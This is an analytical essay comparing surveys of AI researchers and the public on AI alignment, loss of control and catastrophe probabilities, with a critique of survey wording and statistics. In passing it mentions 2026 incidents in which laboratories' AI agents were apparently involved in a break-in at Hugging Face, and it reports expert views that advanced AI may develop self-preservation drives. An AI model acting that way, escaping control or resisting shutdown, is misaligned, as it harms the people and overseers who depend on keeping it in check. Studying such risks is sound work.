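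AI Impacts also asked 912 researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The survey defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. For instance, a system that turns down a loan application would have to give the actual reasons for its decision, not just plausible ones.

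| Will users know an AI system's true reasons in 2028? | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

(The web summary by AI Impacts gives 5 percent for "very unlikely." That must be a slip, because the shares would then add up to only 80 percent.)

Sixty-one percent thought such explanations unlikely, and 20 percent likely. This is ESPAI's most pessimistic result on the subject, but it concerns people's ability to check a system's aims rather than the aims themselves. A system with excellent aims could still be unable to explain itself. If the majority is right about 2028, though, engineers won't be able to find out whether a system is aligned by asking it.

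Researchers were more hopeful about 2043. One of the 11 traits was that an AI system "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions," and the median answer was an even chance. Some researchers probably expect the problem to ease between 2028 and 2043, but the 2028 question was about typical systems, while the 2043 question was about at least some. One unusually transparent system would be enough for a yes in 2043 but not in 2028, so the answers could differ in this way even if researchers expected no progress.

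### How much wrongly set goals worry researchers

In the third kind of ESPAI question, respondents rate how much concern a scenario deserves over the next thirty years. Two of the 11 scenarios are about alignment. In one, a powerful AI system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe." In the other, misaligned AI systems gain great power and leave people with less say over decisions.

When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how much extreme concern they drew in 2023, the two about alignment came seventh and tenth. False information came first, and 86 percent of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control of populations, inequality, and dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses also ranked above both alignment scenarios.

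The order of priorities was similar in 2024. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of researchers considered false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of a very powerful AI with wrongly set goals and 43 percent of an AI that causes a catastrophe. The much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026 had a similar result. According to Playtech, most of its 103 respondents saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in AI's effects on society.

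These rankings show that AI researchers worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm against its makers' wishes. An AI that someone uses to do harm may be perfectly aligned with that user. The rankings don't show that researchers expect AI's aims to turn out well, since deepfakes already exist, whereas a catastrophe caused by wrong goals is uncertain and may be decades away.

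### What public polls can and can't show

There is much less evidence about the public's views, and most of it is indirect. The closest match to ESPAI's question on Russell's argument is Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 item on value alignment, since respondents to both rated how important a problem is. But Zhang and Dafoe's respondents judged a brief item on a long list, while the researchers read a full argument and judged it on its own, so even identical percentages would be weak evidence that the two groups agree.

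Other polls measure views on AI's aims only indirectly. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Some of them may have been picturing a machine that turns against people, and others a general who orders an AI system to launch missiles, in which case the AI does what its user wants. The 63 percent who expected AI to escape human control didn't necessarily think its aims would be harmful either, since a person can expect to lose control of something harmless.

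Hopeful answers are no better a guide to whether people expect AI to have good aims. In the same poll, 60 percent thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, but at least 13 percent must have called both that outcome and the destruction of humanity likely. Questions about trust would have a similar weakness. People may distrust AI because chatbots invent facts, or distrust an AI company because it sells their data, without having any view on what a much more capable system would try to do.

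In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent," and the 2022 answers were similar. Grace and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. That belief could be correct, but the question didn't specify whose concerns or which ones, so the answers are poor evidence about what the public thinks of AI's aims.

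In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In December 2024, 46 percent of AI researchers told AI Impacts that powerful AI with wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. These matching figures don't show that the two groups are equally worried about misaligned AI. The public's figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, while the researchers' figure leaves out those who chose "a little concern." YouGov also asked about human extinction without naming a cause, whereas AI Impacts asked about a specific cause, and the surveys were twenty months apart. The public could be far more or far less worried about misalignment than researchers are.

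These surveys therefore can't show whether the public is ahead of researchers or behind them on alignment. In 2018 the public expected superhuman AI earlier than researchers did, but people who expect it early can hold any view about what aims it will have.

### A question that would allow a comparison

Asking the public and AI researchers the same question could settle much of this. It might read: "Suppose AI systems become better than people at nearly all tasks. How likely is it that the most powerful of them will pursue goals that most people would not want?" Both groups would choose from the same labels, each with a percentage range beside it, or answer "don't know". A second question would ask how likely it is that the owners of such systems will want something harmful and the systems will do it. Without the second question, many people would use the first to express a fear of misuse.

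The words "most people" matter because human values conflict. A respondent asked whether AI will share "human values" may think of their own values and answer no because they expect AI to share a political opponent's values instead.

A pollster would also need to test how much an explanation changes the answers. A random half of each group could read a version of Russell's argument before answering, while the other half answers unprompted. With 1,000 members of the public and 650 researchers, a gap of more than about seven points between the two unprompted halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the explanation moved the public by twenty points and the researchers by two, reporters should not treat the public's unprompted answer as a settled opinion.

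To compare the public's answers with those of AI researchers, both groups would need to be asked the same questions with the same answer choices. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and the researchers it was compared with were not given identical wording and answer choices.

Such a study is feasible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports forecasts by AI researchers and the public on whether AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. This idea is at least as hard to explain to a stranger as a wrongly set goal, but both groups gave probabilities for the same years, as far ahead as 2200. In one set of estimates, the figure for 2100 is about 71 percent for each group.

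LEAP's organizers could ask the question most easily, since they already survey experts and the public during the same weeks. They would need to report computer scientists' answers separately from those of economists and policy analysts. A second sample of ordinary Americans would also help, because LEAP's public panel is unusually engaged and may already have heard Russell's argument.

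## Whether humans will keep control of advanced AI

Pollsters ask the public about control more often than about alignment, but some of their questions are about people's say over AI in their own lives rather than humanity's ability to stop it. A job applicant who can't opt out of an automated screening program has no personal control over it, even though the employer could switch it off. An engineer might choose every program on her laptop and still expect people to lose control of much more capable systems.

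### A say over AI in one's own life

In 2024, Pew asked the public and AI experts about control over AI in people's own lives. The table combines figures from McClain and colleagues with the full results from Pew Research Center (2025).

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Have a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI is used in their life | 14% | 23% |
| Have not too much control, or none | 59% | 46% |
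| Would like more control over how AI is used in their life | 55% | 57% |
| Are comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Are not sure how they feel about it | 26% | 4% |
| Expect AI to reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them | 13% | 51% |

The third row is no evidence that the public and experts share a fear that AI will escape, although a journalist could easily report it as showing that both groups want more control over AI.

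The two groups also agree less than the 55 and 57 percent figures suggest, because so many members of the public were not sure. Excluding people who were not sure, 74 percent of the public and 60 percent of the experts wanted more control.

Sixty-one percent of experts at universities wanted more control, compared with 50 percent of those at private companies. But almost the same share of each group, 47 and 46 percent, said they had little or no control. The academics apparently have no less control than people in industry, but are less content with it.

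At least 8 percent of experts both want more control over AI and expect to trust it with important decisions, since the shares holding each view add up to 108 percent. These experts may want to choose which decisions to hand over.

Some pollsters ask about a related worry, that people will become dependent on AI. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 62 percent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People who depended on AI in this way could still turn it off, but they might not manage well without it.

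### What AI experts think of the off switch

ESPAI surveys researchers about "human inability to control" AI only as a cause of extinction or something similarly bad. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field, covers control more directly. In it, 35 percent of the experts agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

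Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. People qualified if they had at least one accepted paper or one year of postgraduate work in machine learning.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated nine statements, read one of four short texts about AI, and rated the statements again. Field drew the statements from objections that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table shows five of the statements, with the share of respondents who agreed with each before reading a text.

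| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

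(The paper's abstract gives 78 percent for the first statement.)

The 77 percent figure doesn't measure how many experts expect a catastrophe, since an expert can think someone in the field should study the risk without expecting it to happen. At least 20 percent of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them.

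Field divides the experts into two groups by worldview. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the dangers. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Experts who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they favor caution.

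These beliefs are correlated, but the evidence for two separate camps is weak. Field counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so many of the experts could hold a mixture of the two views.

The survey's most striking result is how little many experts knew about AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For "instrumental convergence," the share was 63 percent. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to keep running. (The abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well. By the paper's own table, 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

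Experts who knew more about AI safety were less likely to agree that people can always turn AI off. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

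I would not put much weight on this explanation, for three reasons drawn from the survey's own data.

 

Only about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15 percent is just four of them. The group probably included most of the safety researchers, whose average score implies that none of them agreed with the statement. Without the safety researchers, the figure would be about 22 percent, and chance could fairly easily explain the remaining gap.

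Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field had the experts read either an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment or a news article that didn't mention AGI, and their views hardly changed in either case. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to concern, Russell's argument should have had some visible effect.

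The sample is too small to compare professions. Field classes 66.3 percent of respondents as academics, 16.3 percent as industry staff and 9.3 percent as safety researchers. These percentages match whole numbers of people only if 86 respondents stated their profession, so the groups had 57, 14 and eight members. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

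Still, other evidence suggests that experts are split over control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes broad agreement that the general-purpose AI of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control. But it found that some experts considered loss of control over future systems implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

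### Public polls before the 2026 incidents

Early polls of the public mostly asked about threats rather than control. In the late 2010s, Scott Rasmussen and the firm HarrisX polled 1,004 registered American voters, and 57 percent called AI a threat to the human race, but only about 16 percent called it a very serious one. The question didn't specify whether AI would act against people by itself or someone would use it to do damage.

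Almost half of Americans feared that AI could attack humanity, according to a YouGov poll that made news in June 2024 and was reported in Tellwut's *Poll Reveals Americans' Fears About AI* (2024). The figure appears to come from YouGov's *Emerging Technology*, which surveyed adult US citizens from April 15 to 17, 2024. In that survey, 18 percent were very concerned and 30 percent were somewhat concerned.

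YouGov didn't ask this question of the 15 percent who had said that computers will never become more intelligent than people, but it kept them in the total. Among those who were asked, about 56 percent were concerned. Skipping the others is justified only if an AI has to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. Anyone in the skipped group who thinks a less intelligent but well-armed machine could get out of human control had no chance to say so.

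In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults found that 67 percent expected AI to have consequences "beyond our control," according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. That phrase is so broad that a person could agree because of job losses or fake videos, neither of which requires an AI system to disobey anyone. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll two months later, 63 percent said AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Although the figures are similar, respondents to the two polls may have had different fears in mind.

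YouGov reported that 46 percent of respondents in April 2023 were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In its survey of 1,110 adults from November 27 to December 3, 2024, the share was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. A warning preceded the question in 2023, which may explain part of the ten-point drop.

In the later survey, concern was higher, at 49 percent, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Field similarly found that experts who knew more about safety were more worried. But people who say they know a great deal about AI may mean that they follow the news about it, including the warnings.

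### Whether the incidents changed opinion

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and disclosures about other laboratories' agents followed. According to SmarterArticles, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning about superintelligence, and the head of the company's alignment science team put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If events can change what the public thinks about control, these should have changed it.

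Several pollsters went into the field soon afterward:

- From September 13 to 15, Public First asked 2,064 American adults for POLITICO about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate.
- From September 16 to 18, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.
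- In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) published the results on October 8.
- In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other risk that The Pulse of NH lists.

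Respondents to the hacking question may have been thinking of criminals who use AI to steal passwords, so the result may not be connected to Hugging Face. The AP-NORC question measures what people want from the government, not whether they expect humans to lose control of AI. Each of these results is a single measurement, so it can't show whether opinion has changed.

SmarterArticles nevertheless claims that September's events "did move the numbers." It compares the 63 percent who told Public First there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity with the 53 percent who told Yahoo/YouGov in 2025 that this was likely. But people agree much more readily that there is a "moderate risk" of something than that it is likely. Comparing only the 37 percent who answered "significant" or "almost certain" with Yahoo/YouGov's 53 percent would suggest that fear had fallen.

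The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from two polls on the speed of AI development. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1, 2026, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said it was developing too fast. Because the polls used different samples and slightly different questions, they can't rule out a modest change, but they show no sign of a large one.

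The gap between the parties may have widened, though. In the YouGov poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans did. President Trump called the warnings a hoax between the two polls, which may have persuaded some of his supporters. The same caution about comparing pollsters applies, but a gap that grows from five points to about 25 is harder to attribute to wording.

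Repeated questions from a single pollster are better evidence, but the ones available end before the incidents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026. The same question gave these results in earlier years:

| Date of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
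|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Almost all of the increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's first weeks. In Britain, too, concern that AI threatens human survival rose suddenly in 2023 after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence*. Public opinion about AI can change quickly, and a comparable jump after the 2026 incidents should show up when Pew next asks its question.

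Any such comparison must also account for changes that began before the break-ins. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). If a Quinnipiac poll from late 2026 finds another increase, that trend could explain it rather than the break-ins.

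### How much more worried the public is

Two less familiar questions in Pew's 2024 surveys provide the best-matched comparison of the public and AI experts. Pew asked both groups, within the same eleven weeks and with the same answer choices, how likely AI was to do certain things in the next 20 years.

| Prediction and answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will think on its own: extremely or very likely | 40% | 25% |
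| AI will think on its own: not too likely or not at all likely | 22% | 48% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans: extremely or very likely | 35% | 20% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans: not too likely or not at all likely | 18% | 46% |

The public was 15 percentage points more likely than the experts to choose one of the two strongest answers on each prediction. The experts were more likely to doubt the predictions, by a larger margin, partly because about 14 percent of the public were not sure, compared with 4 or 5 percent of the experts.

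Neither question is exactly about losing control. AI could cause major harm if a government used it as a weapon. "Think on its own" could mean anything from working without instructions to being conscious, and experts may have rejected that phrase because they found it naive. Pew's experts are also a broader group than AI researchers.

In the same surveys, 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Because the two figures are so close, the public's greater worry about harm doesn't seem to come from greater distrust of the companies that would have to keep AI under control.

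Two surveys from late 2024 suggest instead that AI researchers may be more worried than the public. In December 2024, 46 percent of the researchers surveyed by ESPAI thought that a powerful AI with wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. In November or December, 36 percent of the public told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov asked about a more extreme outcome, so the comparison doesn't prove that researchers were more worried, but it makes it hard to claim that the public is far more worried than researchers about losing control.

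In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63 percent expected AI to escape human control, but that result can't settle the matter either. Only 35 percent of Field's experts thought people could always turn AI off, but those who disagreed may have thought only that the off switch would fail occasionally. The evidence supports a gap of about 15 points between the public and Pew's experts on major harm, but it doesn't support a particular figure for the gap on loss of control.

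Rankings of the dangers are easier to compare than the percentages. In the CBS News poll, more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. Researchers in the 2023 and 2024 ESPAI waves also ranked false information, which people can spread with AI, well above AI systems with wrongly set goals.

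## How likely each group thinks an AI catastrophe is

Some surveys ask directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, rather than asking separately about superhuman AI, alignment and control. Respondents must then judge all three at once, along with several assumptions that the question rarely mentions, such as whether losing control of an AI system would kill people and whether people could recover from the early damage. The answer also depends on how many years the question allows.

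### From three claims to one probability

A hypothetical respondent might give AI a 0.8 chance of surpassing humans, a 0.3 chance of having misaligned aims if it does, and a 0.3 chance of escaping control if both happen. Her probability for all three would be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072, or about 7 percent.

Small differences in the probabilities people give each step lead to large differences in their final estimates. Someone who gives each of the last two steps 0.5 instead of 0.3 gets 20 percent, while someone who gives each 0.2 gets about 3 percent. The first estimate is about six times the second, though the two people differ by no more than 0.3 on any step.

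She still has to adjust the 7 percent to get her probability of a catastrophe. If she thinks only half of such cases would end in mass death, the figure falls to 3.6 percent. She then has to add the probability of catastrophes that don't require any of the three steps, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a virus.

We can learn very little about how likely people think the whole chain is from the fact that majorities call each step likely. If 60 percent of the public call each of three claims likely, the share who accept all three could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent, depending on how much the groups overlap. Even a person who accepts all three may think the combination unlikely. If "likely" means a probability of 0.6 to her at every step, the product is about 22 percent, and if it means 0.9, the product is about 73 percent. A pollster who offers only the word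 "likely" would record the same answers in both cases.

### What AI researchers expect in the long run

AI Impacts gives every ESPAI respondent a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Researchers assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity. These range from "extremely good," with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad," with human extinction as the example. Grace and colleagues report these results:

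| ESPAI wave | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for extremely bad outcomes | — | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | — | 48% | 38% |
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |

In 2023, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. They make up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 58 percent who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that high a chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

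Little of this appeared in the headlines, which according to Scientific American were all variations on researchers seeing a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so some researchers may have been thinking of something short of extinction.

The median can also stay the same when opinions change. It was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10 percent fell by ten percentage points, a drop much too large to be chance. Part of the drop may be due to the many people who abandoned the 2022 survey before the end. In 2023 researchers also expected HLMI 13 years earlier than they had in 2022, so expecting it sooner evidently did not make them expect it to go worse.

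Portfolio reports 2024 results from ESPAI's separate question on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which has three wordings. On the most general wording, the median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, although opinion changed only slightly. The mean in 2024 was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three wordings, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

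When the 2023 answers are pooled in the same way, about 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. A rise of four or five points was therefore enough to take that share past half and double the median. Chance alone would produce a shift that large in only about one in a hundred surveys, so respondents probably had become somewhat more pessimistic. But the response rate had also fallen from 15 to 10 percent, and a slightly different mix of respondents could explain a four-point rise.

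Two other surveys of researchers give some idea of how much the 5 percent figure depends on the survey. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences, in which the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 2 percent. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists, in which 36 percent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in that survey's target group answered, and "plausible" could mean almost any probability above zero.

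A much larger survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and had them answer in their own words. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. The team describes the survey in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not."

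The question doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can still worry most about false information, which is already spreading and was also the top concern when researchers rated their concerns in ESPAI. The London result does show that very few researchers think of extinction first when nobody has mentioned it. ESPAI can't show this because its questions mention extinction.

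### Catastrophes counted in deaths

"Extremely bad" and "severe disempowerment" leave a lot to the respondent's imagination. The Forecasting Research Institute uses stricter definitions, which count the dead. In its 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities of AI causing extinction by 2100, with the range of sampling uncertainty around each:

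| Group in the 2022 tournament | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters'. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only about 30 AI experts, and the two groups' intervals just overlap. Experts on nuclear weapons and disease gave AI nearly the same figure as the AI experts did.

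Participants also judged a milder catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same threshold in a LEAP wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. This time it asked for separate probabilities depending on how fast AI advances up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The LEAP figures here are from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

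| Median chance that AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts thought a catastrophe on this scale was four times as likely as extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely. So in most of the AI disasters these forecasters expect, most of humanity survives. If one survey asks about "catastrophe" and another asks about "extinction", their figures will probably differ by about this much even if the respondents agree completely.

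The LEAP experts' answers depend heavily on the scenario. The probability they give for a catastrophe is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Even under slow progress, they give a 2 percent probability by 2100, which makes sense because the scenario describes AI only up to 2030, and much could change in the following seventy years.

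The table has no overall figure for LEAP's experts, but for 2100 it should be between 2 and 10 percent, assuming they think faster progress is more dangerous. That is below the 12 percent from the tournament's AI experts, even though AI advanced a great deal in the four years between the surveys. The difference is probably because the surveys had different respondents. LEAP's experts come from several professions, while the tournament's AI experts were a small group who had volunteered to spend months thinking about existential risks.

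LEAP also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives these a 15 percent chance by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes about 30 percent of the risk to AI.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accident. Some gave lower probabilities of catastrophe because they expected such an accident to prompt protective laws long before a tenth of humanity had died. Neither side has much evidence, since governments have never had to respond to an AI accident on that scale.

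### A smaller disaster, and the public's answers

The institute surveyed the public and superforecasters in the same wave, but its summary gives only the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people. It gives all three groups' answers for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent.

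This is the fairest available comparison of how likely the public and experts think serious harm from AI is. All three groups gave probabilities in answer to the same question during the same three weeks. The public's percentages for extinction are hardly usable, because asking for odds instead can make the estimates almost a million times lower. This problem should be smaller for an event that may well happen.

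The public was much less worried than the experts on this question. But in Pew's 2024 surveys, the share expecting major harm from AI was 15 points higher among the public than among experts.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. An expert could expect an AI accident that kills 50 people, as a single ferry accident can, and still tell Pew that "major harm to humans" is unlikely. LEAP's public participants also expect slower progress than its experts do, which gives AI fewer chances to cause an accident, and they are a less typical sample than Pew's. Whether the public seems more or less afraid of AI than experts are depends on the kind of harm in the question.

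Whether superforecasters or experts give the higher probability also depends on the size of the disaster. LEAP's superforecasters thought the small disaster more likely than its experts did, but the tournament's superforecasters gave extinction only an eighth of the probability that the AI experts gave it. If the two sets of superforecasters think alike, they expect AI to do a lot of damage but think it very unlikely to cause human extinction.

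LEAP's forecasters most often expected the disaster to come from AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. An AI system could misroute electricity and cut off a hospital without being smarter than people, so we can't infer much from the 62 percent figure about whether experts expect superhuman AI to escape control.

Outside LEAP, the public has mostly answered in words rather than numbers. Public First's September 2026 poll for POLITICO covered five countries besides the United States, with more than 2,000 people in each. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, 55 to 65 percent of people in every country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 22 to 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was close to two-thirds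 in the United States, Britain, France and Canada, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

American and European answers were similar except at the extreme. In the United States, 17 percent of people said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of about 11 percent in the other five countries and 12 percent across all six. This similarity helps when comparing the public with ESPAI respondents, most of whom are not American, but the six-country survey included no Asian country.

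How these answers compare with the researchers' depends on what people mean by "moderate risk". Among Americans, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. If they mean anything above 5 percent, their answers are close to those of the researchers, 58 percent of whom gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance in 2023. If they mean 25 percent or more, the comparable figure for researchers in the 2024 ESPAI is 26 percent, so the public is more than twice as likely to be that worried. Both readings are reasonable, since many people would call a 5 percent chance of dying in an operation a serious risk but might ignore a 5 percent chance of rain.

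### Three expert surveys from 2026

Three more surveys of experts came out in 2026. Their results look far apart, mostly because the organizers recruited respondents and defined "catastrophe" in different ways.

In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. With practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

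The panel came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They were AI experts in a broad sense, and some had jobs that involve thinking about what could go wrong. The organizers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Opinions tend to converge in this process, so agreement in the last round is partly a product of the method.

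The study's figures look very high compared with LEAP's. If each of 18 independent risks had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance that a much smaller disaster would happen by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2031. Together, those answers imply a chance of only about 16 percent by 2031. The 18 risks are not independent, since a single cyberattack could count under several of them, but they would have to overlap almost completely to bring 85 percent down to 16.

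The MIT study's definition of catastrophe probably explains more. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or, as IDM puts it, civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert who thinks AI surveillance is about to end privacy could report a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

The money threshold may also be fairly easy to meet. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that rate, total losses from American cybercrime alone would pass $100 billion within five years. AI would be responsible for only part of that total, and panelists may have pictured one large event rather than losses added up over several years. Still, the study's "more than 10 percent" doesn't measure the same thing as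 the 10 percent chance that ESPAI's median researcher gave to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent.

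That is two and a half times the median in the 2024 ESPAI. The summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war and disease, which raises the figure somewhat. The selection of respondents probably raises it much more. People lead AI safety organizations because they consider AI dangerous, and the organizers chose which of these leaders to invite. Some readers complained that the invitations favored one school of thought. These leaders may know more about the danger than ordinary researchers do, but people who joined the field because they were worried would give high estimates whether or not the worry is well founded.

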